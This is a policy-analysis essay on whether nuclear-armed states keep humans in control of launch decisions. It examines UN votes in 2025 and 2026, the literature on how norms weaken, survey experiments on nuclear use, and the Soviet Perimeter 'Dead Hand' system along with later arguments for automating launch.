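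The three governments gave no other reason, so the rest is inference. The request to publish policies probably bothered them. To "operationalize" human control, a government would have to decide which actions count as critical, and these three have left that question open since 2022. They may also have disliked the text's link to disarmament. In the same speech, they denied that the ban treaty contributes in any way to customary international law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding. A government worried about contributing to such law has a motive to oppose even a non-binding "demand", because critics could later cite a yes vote as evidence that it had accepted an obligation.

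The three governments made clear that their vote did not signal a change of policy. Immediately after criticising the resolution, they reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In its own speech on 3 November, the United States referred delegates to this joint statement, so the Trump administration clearly supported it. The administration thereby reaffirmed the broad promise of 2022, not only the narrower sentence from Lima.

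Russia offered no such reassurance. Its delegate told the committee that it was counterproductive to separate nuclear AI from strategic stability, the balance that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another, and that the states with nuclear weapons should lead any discussion. He also argued that, without agreed definitions of AI and human control, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Russia has a point about definitions, and India and Switzerland raised similar concerns. But a government that objected only to vague wording could have abstained, as India did, or stated its own policy in words it considered clear. Russia did neither that day; it voted no and urged other delegations to do the same.

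India abstained, but its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues had listed India among four nuclear-armed states with no clear official position on the matter, so this policy statement adds real support for the norm, even though it came in a speech explaining why India would not vote for the norm. India's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its delegate spoke mainly of complexity and possible benefits when discussing the rest of NC3.

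China and Pakistan both explained other votes on 30 October, but neither mentioned this one. China's abstention seems puzzling, because the Assembly had quoted the Lima sentence with approval and asked other states to follow its example. Speaking about a Japanese resolution at the same meeting, China's delegate objected to attempts to make transparency about nuclear forces a uniform standard, and insisted that each country should take such measures voluntarily and in line with its own conditions. This may explain the abstention, since a state with that view could easily accept human control but be unwilling to publish its doctrine on it. Pakistan's reasons are harder to infer from its speech. Its delegate complained that other texts ignored the legitimate security concerns of states that rely on nuclear weapons to deter aggression, and he may have thought the same of Mexico's.

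Israel and North Korea, the other two states on Su and colleagues' list, voted against the resolution. When they spoke on 30 October, they too discussed only other texts.

### The American turn against global rules on AI

The Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI that day, one on nuclear command, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed all three. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one, which suggests that the change of government in Washington made a difference on the other two.

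The United States changed its vote on military AI in general. Klare reports that it supported a resolution in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, arguing that the text might lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 votes to 5.

No such comparison is possible for nuclear command, because the Assembly had never voted on it before. But Britain and France also voted with the United States here, although their other votes suggest they had no objection in principle to UN resolutions on military AI. The American vote therefore probably owed little to Trump, and a Democratic administration might well have voted the same way.

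The general resolution led to a three-day "informal exchange" on military AI between governments and campaigners in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Mexico's resolution provided for no comparable meeting, but RSIS still considers the resolution a key platform for further talks about the human role in NC3. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls it a cautious step that is still limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The second assessment seems more accurate, because Mexico had promoted the draft partly by promising that it would set up no new process, and an agenda item lets governments discuss the subject without requiring them to say anything new.

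American resistance to international rules hardened in 2026. At a Security Council meeting that September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and what he saw as an attempt to pass responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation. Russia persuaded another Assembly committee, the Second, to adopt its own resolution on AI, by 79 votes to 57, but that resolution covers poorer countries' access to technology and expressly excludes military uses. China favoured international limits on AI and Russia sponsored UN resolutions about it, but neither had been willing to vote for a resolution on nuclear command.

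Washington and Beijing also announced an AI dialogue that month. Talks between two governments avoid what the Americans object to most, and China accepted human control of the decision in such a meeting in 2024. If the two governments ever want to define the words they both published in Lima, they are more likely to do it in private talks than in a committee of 193 states. Russia likewise asked in 2025 for a discussion led by the states that have the weapons. But the American delegate had told the First Committee that disarmament was blocked because China and Russia refused to engage in meaningful arms control, so the nuclear powers could agree that they should lead the discussion and still not hold it.

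### Promises repeated in 2026

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years, and the nuclear powers submit national reports to it. In its report for the 2026 conference, the United States retained its pledge to keep a human in the loop. The report is better evidence of US policy than the joint statement of October 2025 because it is the government's own account. A diplomat might have copied the joint statement's wording from an earlier one with little thought.

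Russia's report called human judgment an "immutable constant", which was stronger in tone than anything Moscow had offered before. Unlike General Karakaev's phrase "currently impractical" in December 2024, this wording does not make human control depend on the state of technology. Taken at face value, it moved Russia from a practical reason for human control towards a principled one, or at least towards the language of one. But "judgment" is looser than "decision", and someone could claim to have exercised it months in advance, when setting the conditions under which an automatic system would fire. Only months earlier, Russia had also told the First Committee that nobody could usefully make commitments about human control before defining it.

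The conference ended in May without consensus, the same outcome as in 2022. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that a Japanese-led resolution on disarmament noted the failure that October. Without consensus, anything the delegates drafted about human control has no standing as an agreed text of the treaty's members. But even an agreed text would have represented only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India and Pakistan reject the treaty, Israel has never joined it and North Korea says that it has left.

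Countries without nuclear weapons kept pressing for human control. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the ban treaty ended their first review conference with a declaration. They warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks, and they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, along with 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

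The declaration required nothing new of the parties, since they have no nuclear weapons to control. But it put them in a slightly awkward position, because asking for human control of an arsenal can sound like accepting the arsenal. Zimbabwe's delegate had addressed this problem in the First Committee the year before, explaining that his country's vote for Mexico's resolution did not condone using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and that risk reduction could not replace disarmament. Mexico's draft starts from the same position. The norm's most numerous supporters treat human control as a stopgap until the weapons are gone, while the American, British and French governments present it as part of what makes their possession of nuclear weapons responsible. This difference may help explain why those supporters and the most important states the norm is meant to bind so rarely endorse the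 same document.

### Survival or lack of a test

One reading of these two years is that the norm survived a hostile change of government. The Trump administration had shown that it would abandon positions it disliked. It reversed the American vote on military AI and voted against a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, explaining that several paragraphs conflicted with its policy or were under review. Britain voted for that resolution, so the administration was also willing to break with a close ally on a nuclear question. But it kept the American commitment to human control, repeating the broadest version of the promise jointly with Britain and France and then the American version on its own.

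The speeches also support this reading by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, which is whether those who seem to depart from a norm feel obliged to explain themselves. The three Western governments felt a need to reaffirm human control when they voted against Mexico's text, and India stated its policy when it abstained. Nobody in the two debates defended giving a machine the decision. Even Russia, which rejected the resolution most thoroughly, criticized its timing, vocabulary and forum but did not object to human control itself.

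The other reading is that the norm survived because nothing tested it. Trump's officials gave up as little by keeping the promise in 2025 as Biden's had by making it in 2022. A government can want the fastest possible development of AI, and as little supervision of it as possible by the UN or any other international body, and still expect its president to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If this reading is right, the new administration was less hostile to the norm than to the institutions that tried to adopt it.

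The resolution was a small test of the nuclear powers' support for the norm, and the only one that required more than a one-sentence statement. It called on them to publish how human control works in practice and, if they were willing, to tell others about it. None of the nine voted for it. Their refusal shows that their support did not extend to steps that might have let others begin to check it. It does not show that they intend to break the norm, since governments keep much of their nuclear planning secret for reasons unrelated to AI. Any of them could have voted against Mexico's text, on whatever grounds, and still done what it asked, for example by publishing a definition of "critical".

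The second reading seems right about the strength of the norm, and the first seems right about a narrower but useful point. Before 2025, one could reasonably suspect that the American promise was one administration's project and would end with it. That suspicion now looks mistaken. India and Russia have also stated a position that neither had clearly stated before, which their future governments would have to explain away if they abandoned it. But surviving a change of president doesn't show that a pledge would survive a change in military interests, which did not happen in these two years.

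## How have comparable norms weakened?

As far as outsiders can tell, no government has yet had to give up a military advantage it wanted in order to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Other restraints on war have required governments to give up such advantages. Governments have sometimes kept to them anyway, and sometimes broken them, redefined them or formally left them. Four of these restraints give some idea of what could happen to human control once keeping it means giving up a military advantage.

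### Why norms decline

Researchers in the 1990s mainly studied how norms arise and spread, and paid little attention to established norms that later fail. In *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) traced decline to violations that nobody punishes. They consider a norm to have disappeared when people no longer describe the new practice as a violation.

*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six case studies to explain why some challenged norms disappear while others only narrow. Challengers often try to renegotiate a norm if it belongs to an international body or negotiating system. Otherwise, they stop complying with it. They succeed if they are stronger than the norm's defenders. In that case, a precise norm in changing circumstances tends to disappear because its wording leaves no room for reinterpretation, while a vague norm in stable circumstances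 tends to survive with a narrower scope.

Human control has no dedicated negotiating body, so on this account we would expect states to quietly stop complying without proposing any amendment. The sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima is fairly precise, which on this view makes it brittle. The American promise of 2022 doesn't define which actions are "critical", so its scope could shrink without anyone abandoning it. However, it doesn't fit the second pattern neatly, because AI is changing the circumstances quickly.

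Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that how a dispute affects a norm depends on what people are disputing. They may dispute its application, meaning whether it covers a particular situation and what it requires there, or its validity, meaning whether anyone should follow it at all. People who argue about application still take the obligation for granted, so they can recognise a violation and object to it. People who doubt the obligation itself have less reason to comply or to criticise those who don't.

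Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's example of a harmless dispute is the responsibility to protect, which UN members adopted in 2005. It obliges states to protect their people from genocide and similar crimes, and obliges other states to step in when a government fails badly. Governments have disagreed over what this required in Darfur, Libya and Syria. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone, the French foreign minister invoked the norm and other governments rejected his reading. That dispute clarified that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. By contrast, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think the ban on commercial whaling, which took hold in the 1980s, weakened because the dispute moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified.

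*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) kept the distinction between disputes over a norm's application and disputes over its validity. It found that a norm withstands disputes over application as long as they do not become permanent, a danger the 2013 paper had already mentioned. In the recent cases it covered, disputes shifted to validity because states thought the procedures of international institutions were unfair. By these standards, the UN debate of 2025 was mostly reassuring, since governments disputed definitions, timing and the choice of forum, and none defended handing the decision to a machine. But the meaning of "critical" has been unsettled since 2022, and Russia's complaint that nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion is partly a complaint about procedure.

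Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that norms belong to larger structures of rules and can recover even from widespread violation. Norms that seem to have died have usually been modified, replaced or become obsolete, and an apparently declining norm often returns later in another form. This seems a fair correction to studies that infer a norm's death from a count of violations. It is less reassuring about nuclear launches, because the first serious violation could start a war that left little for a recovered norm to protect. Modification is also dangerous if the modified norm allows what the original was meant to prevent.

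### Submarines and merchant ships

The older law of naval war allowed a warship to stop and search an enemy merchant ship. The warship could sometimes sink it, but only after bringing the people on board to safety. In 1930 the leading naval powers agreed that submarines must follow the same rule. The London Protocol of 1936 opened the rule to all states, and Germany accepted it. The rule rested on the humanitarian principle that civilian sailors and passengers should not drown because of their ship's cargo.

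The rule also removed most of a submarine's military value. A submarine depends on staying hidden and is vulnerable on the surface even to a small gun. It has no room for a merchant crew, and lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as a place of safety. When war began in 1939, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and Germany loosened its orders step by step until its submarines were sinking ships without warning.

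The American case is more instructive because the United States had entered the First World War largely over unrestricted submarine warfare. Within hours of Pearl Harbor, its Pacific fleet received an order to wage the same kind of warfare against Japan. Theatrum Belli's *Du protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* cites the historian Joel Holwitt, who found that the order came from an existing plan rather than directly from President Roosevelt. The naval staff was convinced that Japan would fight without limits too. American submarines then attacked without warning, even when they had not identified the ship.

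The navy had prepared to break the rule while the country still publicly supported it, and neither kind of dispute that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann describe had taken place in public. The planners already expected Japan to violate the rule, so they did not need it to do so first. A similar expectation could undermine human control of nuclear launches, since no government can see whether its rivals have kept people in charge.

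After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and American navies had fought similarly. Panke and Petersohn treated the norm as having disappeared, while Percy and Sandholtz include it among norms wrongly pronounced dead. Even if the rule survived in law, it did little to restrain the main naval powers in the first major war after they agreed to it.

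### Torture after 2001

The 1984 UN Convention against Torture bans torture without exception, even in war or a public emergency. Few norms are more clearly based on principle. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA nevertheless subjected prisoners to waterboarding, a form of near-drowning, and other brutal methods in secret prisons. American officials feared another attack and believed these methods would produce information to prevent it.

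The Bush administration narrowed the definition of torture rather than claiming a right to torture. A Justice Department memorandum of August 2002 said that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and President Bush continued to say that the United States did not torture. In form, this was a dispute over how the ban applied, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider normal. They even suggest that an American breach might strengthen the ban if Washington defended the breach as an exception or other states condemned it.

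The memorandum shows a weakness in their distinction. A government can accept a norm as valid and still define its key term so narrowly that the norm forbids very little. The norm of human control leaves "critical" actions undefined, so a narrow definition is probably a greater danger to it than an open challenge.

The American government later retreated. Journalists, leaked photographs and prisoners' lawyers exposed much of the abuse, the Justice Department withdrew the memorandum, and President Obama banned cruel treatment of detainees in one of his first official acts. *How Norms Die*, an article on torture and assassination in American security policy, concedes that Obama arguably revived the norm, since norms can lie dormant and return. Ryder McKeown, who wrote in 2009 of the "slow death" of the torture norm, was less hopeful. He thought public challenges always did a norm some lasting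 damage, even if its defenders restored most of its strength.

As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and worse. This lends McKeown's argument some support, because Trump openly challenged the norm's validity, which Bush had never done. But he did not restore the practice in his first term, and Congress had by then written limits on interrogation into law. The norm's basis in principle did not prevent torture under Bush, but it gave critics a fixed standard to use once they knew what had happened. The norm of human control over launch decisions has less chance of a similar recovery, because violating it would involve no prisoners who could later describe what happened.

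### Leaving the mine treaty

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines, whose rapid spread in 1997 Finnemore and Sikkink described, also has a humanitarian basis. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and it can kill decades after a war ends. Campaigners added the prudential argument that mines had limited military use and armies could manage without them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakened the prudential argument for Russia's neighbours to remain in the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia had never joined the treaty, and its minefields helped to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced a few weeks later that it would also leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland in early 2026.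 Under the treaty, a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal, so Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

The five governments that left the mine ban treaty argued that the threat had changed. They did not say that the ban had been a mistake or that mines were harmless, and they promised to keep observing humanitarian law and protecting civilians. Their position fits neither of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's categories well. They understood what the treaty required and did not reject its purpose, but they no longer thought it was safe to comply when a neighboring rival had never been bound by it. Their support for the ban had depended on a degree of safety, which few people mentioned at the time.

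A nuclear-armed state could make the same argument about human control, saying that the norm is right in general but too dangerous to follow when an enemy has automated its launches. But even governments facing the same threat from Russia responded differently. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, as did the great majority of the treaty's more than 160 members.

A party that wants to leave the treaty must notify the others and explain its reasons, and it remains bound for another six months. Opponents of withdrawal therefore knew which governments were leaving and had time to try to dissuade them, but failed. The norm of human control has no such procedure, so a government could stop observing it without telling anyone and still get credit for its promise.

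### The long non-use of nuclear weapons

The norm against using nuclear weapons is the closest comparison to the norm of human control over launch decisions, and it has held. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although several have fought wars in which they could have done so. Scholars disagree about why none did.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, not just unwise. In her account, few American leaders felt this strongly in 1945, and anti-nuclear movements, smaller states and eventually officials themselves built up the belief over the following decades. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration resented the growing habit of treating nuclear weapons as different from other weapons and tried to make them seem ordinary. By the 1991 Gulf War, senior American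 officials gave little serious thought to using them.

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, sees non-use as a "tradition" that rests more on prudence. He argues that leaders have held back largely because using a nuclear weapon would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Moral feeling makes these consequences worse, but leaders still weigh them. Paul also points out that several nuclear powers have kept plans and doctrines for using the weapons first, which would be odd if they regarded use as truly taboo.

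The two accounts make different predictions for cases where a nuclear strike would be very useful. People who observe a taboo should still refuse, while people who follow a tradition might not. Past crises don't show which account is right, because in most of them a nuclear strike would also have brought little military gain or a high risk of escalation. Researchers have therefore used survey experiments, where they can make the weapon more useful and keep everything else the same.

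### The survey experiments

In an experiment for *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked several hundred Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional weapons. They gave different groups different odds of success. When both options had a 90% chance, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional option had only a 45% chance, about half did. They concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

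*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a harder case resembling President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran has started a war, and the president can either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock the Iranian government into surrender. The polling company YouGov gave different groups different versions of the bombing. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67% preferred a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 55.6% preferred a nuclear attack with the same death toll. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half preferred the nuclear attack even when it would kill two million. If the president had already chosen that attack, 60% would approve. Sagan told Stanford News in *Public opinion unlikely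 to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) that support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

The two attacks that killed 100,000 people provide the most direct evidence about a taboo, since they differed only in the type of weapon. Support was about eleven percentage points lower for the nuclear attack, which is a real aversion, but most respondents were still willing to use the nuclear weapon.

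Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied the number of American lives at stake. In autumn 2024 they divided 2,957 American adults among fourteen versions of the Iran scenario. In most versions, a nuclear strike would end the war and prevent any further American deaths, although the United States was expected to win the ground war without one.

| Expected American deaths if the ground war continued | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 | Preferred a strike killing 2 million |
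|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | More than 20% | More than 20% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support for the smaller strike thus more than tripled as the strike became more useful to Americans. Respondents who had first considered only the larger strike also became more willing to support a nuclear attack when the researchers added the smaller one as an option. Someone who thought nuclear use was always forbidden would have had no reason to change their answer. People with strongly punitive views on subjects such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those with the least punitive views.

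Slovic and colleagues take the rise in support as evidence against a taboo. That seems right for the public as a whole, but in every row of the table at least half of the respondents rejected the nuclear strike. Some probably followed a rule and others weighed the consequences. A survey that reports only the total can't show how many were in each group.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes and context, so they designed their own experiment around remarks Trump made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Slovic and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so their percentages are not estimates for the whole country. Because the public does not order nuclear strikes, the answers are better evidence that voters would tolerate a strike than that a president would choose one.

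The results extend beyond Americans judging their own government. A researcher writing for Lawfare found 37% to 54% support for a nuclear attack in experiments in the United States and India, and respondents were no less supportive when an ally carried it out. However, none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. The experiments therefore left out the fear of nuclear retaliation, which is one of the strongest prudential reasons for restraint and which any leader facing another nuclear power would feel.

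These experiments suggest that if people reject a weapon only because it isn't useful, their restraint will last only until it becomes useful. In the Syrian scenario, support for the nuclear strike was higher among respondents who read that the conventional alternative was less likely to work, and no one had to persuade them that nuclear weapons were morally acceptable. Engineers could produce a similar effect by building more accurate nuclear weapons that kill fewer civilians.

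The same reasoning applies to any support for human control that is as conditional as General Karakaev's "currently impractical". But these surveys asked about using a weapon, not about who or what should decide to use it. People might be less willing to trade away human judgement than to accept a nuclear strike, and the case for treating human judgement as a matter of principle needs to be examined separately.

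### Where human control is exposed

The norm of human control shares some risk factors with the norms that weakened, and it has others to a greater degree than any of the four did.

| Norm | Whose compliance matters most | Can outsiders see a violation? | Regular public reaffirmation | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules | A few naval powers | Yes | None | Failed in the Second World War |
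| Ban on torture | Nearly every state | Often only after leaks | Reports to a UN committee, court cases | Broken after 2001, partly restored |
| Mine ban | Every state with mines | Usually | Annual meetings and reports | Five states have left since 2025 |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | Nine states | At once | Commemorations at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Held through several wars and crises |
| Human control | Nine states | Hardly ever | None of its own | None known |

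Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a single defection could defeat the norm's purpose. The mine ban has many more members, and losing five of them has not defeated its purpose. A small group might find it easier to negotiate, but the naval powers of the 1930s were also few, and their agreement broke down even though they had settled on a precise text.

The norm's most serious weakness is probably that violations are hard to see. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann judge a norm's strength by whether states mostly comply with it and whether they still call violations violations. Nobody can apply either test to software inside a secret command system. A government might violate the norm for years without criticism. It might also wrongly suspect a rival of violating it and respond in kind, much as the American navy acted on its expectations about Japan.

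Human control isn't reinforced by regular public practices either. Parties to the mine treaty report on their stockpiles, and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have spent decades describing what nuclear weapons do. Governments repeat their promises of human control in speeches and national reports, but they don't have to explain each year how they are keeping them. Their compliance has also not yet been tested, so it is weaker evidence of a durable norm than eighty years of nuclear non-use.

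The comparisons are imperfect, and some of the differences favour human control. A navy that ignored the submarine rules gained a powerful way to fight, whereas a leader who automates a launch gives up personal power over the most important decision the state can make, which few leaders do willingly. Scholars and campaigners also noticed these four cases because something dramatic had happened or was widely feared, so the cases cannot show how often norms in general survive.

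Human control is also more fragile because a government could give up much of its control over a launch without any official deciding to do so, through a series of software upgrades that each seemed sensible. The American officers who ordered unrestricted submarine warfare knew what they were doing, as did the parliaments that voted to leave the mine treaty, and so would a president who used a nuclear weapon.

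## Why might a state automate its nuclear launch?

Strategists have offered two reasons for a state to automate its nuclear launch. A machine could retaliate after an attack had killed everyone authorized to order a launch, and it could carry out a threat that nobody would expect a human to carry out. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for retaliation in the 1980s. As far as outsiders know, no state has yet automated a launch to back up a threat, but an experiment with British politicians suggests that doing so might bring some advantage.

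### Retaliation without leaders

A nuclear-armed state deters attack largely by promising a second strike, meaning retaliation after it has absorbed an attack. A second strike requires both surviving missiles and someone to order their launch. In what strategists call a decapitation attack, an enemy kills the state's leaders and cuts their communications, and so might escape retaliation even if the arsenal is still largely intact.

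Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation, a strike aimed at killing them, in the late 1970s, David Hoffman, author of the history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009). Moscow had deployed its SS-20 missiles, and NATO was preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in Europe. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews with former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. One of them, Vitalii Kataev of the Communist Party's defence department, reasoned that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

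The Soviet Union could already launch on warning. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact and that radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding. This plan depended on the leaders being alive, within reach and willing to act on a warning, and the Soviet military wanted a backup in case they weren't.

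### How Perimeter worked

It built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct the system from interviews with former Soviet officers, and HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki, adds some detail about its rules. By these accounts it worked roughly as follows:

1. The Soviet authorities switched the system on in a crisis. In normal times it was off.
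2. Sensors measured light, radiation, air pressure and tremors in the ground for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the readings indicated an explosion, the system tested its communication links to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If the links worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. Its designers took a working link to mean that someone who could order retaliation was still alive.
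5. If the links were dead, the system transferred launch authority to duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
6. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles that remained in their silos.

The accounts differ on whether authority transfers immediately. In the wiki's version, the bunker gains authority as soon as the communications link fails. Horowitz and colleagues describe a timer that runs before the transfer, during which the General Staff could still send an order to halt. The timer would have been a safeguard, because communications can fail for ordinary reasons and a living commander would have had some time to restore contact.

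Accounts also disagree about who was in the bunker. In *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, Beudot puts three duty officers there and says the system entered service in 1985. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Nicholas Thompson's 2009 Wired article, mentions a single man with a launch button. Thompson relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Later descriptions that repeat Thompson's article therefore add little independent evidence.

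The officers kept a human in the loop, since on these accounts no missile would leave its silo unless they fired the command rockets. But they would have had to decide in a sealed bunker, out of contact with the General Staff, and based mostly on the same sensor readings that had put them in charge.

Perimeter may have outlived the Soviet Union. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson described it as still in place but on lower alert. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, think it may still be active in some form.

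### The version without people

Soviet planners also considered removing the duty officers and having the sensors trigger the command rockets directly. General Andrian Danilevich told his American interviewers that the Soviets explored such systems, judged them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) also cites several other interviewees, who maintained that the Soviet Union did deploy the automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis.

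Korobushin was one of those who contradicted Danilevich. In December 1992 he described a system, already in place, that would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that the system was not switched on.

The interviews don't settle whether the system included duty officers. Hines and colleagues prepared the record of Korobushin's interview from notes and warn that their material varies in detail and completeness. Korobushin may have left out the duty officers because he was explaining what would happen at the silos, where crews would have had nothing to do. Horowitz and colleagues point out that former officials who denied that a dead hand ever became operational may have meant only a fully automatic one. The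 accounts that include duty officers are more detailed, and Danilevich gives a plausible reason for keeping the officers, so a partly automated system seems more likely.

If Danilevich was right, the Soviet Union is the only state known to have considered a fully automatic launch system and rejected it. It did so for practical reasons. Danilevich told his interviewers that the system would be dangerous and unreliable, but he did not say that it would be wrong for any machine to make such a decision. A safe and reliable system would have met the objections he gave.

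### Why keep it secret?

The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter. This secrecy seems self-defeating, because a guarantee of retaliation cannot deter an enemy who hasn't heard of it, as the title character points out in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson described the system to him.

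WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which two of Thompson's sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, explain that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was to "cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to see whether an ambiguous warning is false.

Perimeter would have left the final decision to a few isolated officers, but it might also have given Soviet leaders more time to make their own earlier decision. That is a serious argument for partial automation, and a slightly awkward one for defenders of human control. How much time the system gave leaders depended on whether they believed it would work and remembered it under pressure. It was also dangerous, because the authorities would have turned it on in the conditions in which a stray explosion and a broken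 communications link were most likely to coincide. Missiles on submarines give a leader much the same reason to wait, without requiring a machine to infer that he is dead.

### Officers instead of machines

The United States dealt with the same fear mainly by delegating to people. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders advance permission to retaliate if an attack destroyed Washington. The United States also automated the sending of orders. Horowitz and colleagues describe a system that Strategic Air Command had from 1968, which a person had to start but which could then deliver its message even if an attack destroyed the command centres. Korobushin believed that American flying command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands, and he boasted that the Soviet Union developed a "similar but better" system in 1977.

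Delegating launch authority keeps a person's judgement in the decision, but the state has to choose how far down the ranks the authority should go. Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk interview with Vaddi and McGuire, asked whether it should pass to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or to a 35-year-old in West Germany or Turkey. Delegating further down makes it more likely that somebody survives to use the authority, but it also raises the risk that an officer uses it without good reason.

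Leaders who fear their own officers may prefer to automate launch. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation could appeal to a regime that worries about a coup, because it would let a few trusted people keep control of the arsenal.

A government's confidence that its forces would survive an attack matters too. Horowitz and colleagues expect states with a secure second strike to see little benefit in automation, and states with vulnerable arsenals to accept more risk. North Korea, which has a small arsenal and a single ruler, adopted a law in September 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law probably refers to a standing order that officers would carry out, since it doesn't mention a machine. But automation would be a smaller step for a government that has already decided to retaliate without a fresh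 order.

### An American dead hand?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States should consider a dead hand of its own. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's paper, summarises the argument. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might therefore cripple the American command system before anyone could order retaliation, and an enemy who believed this would be less deterred from attacking. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", though they admitted that the idea might seem unfathomable.

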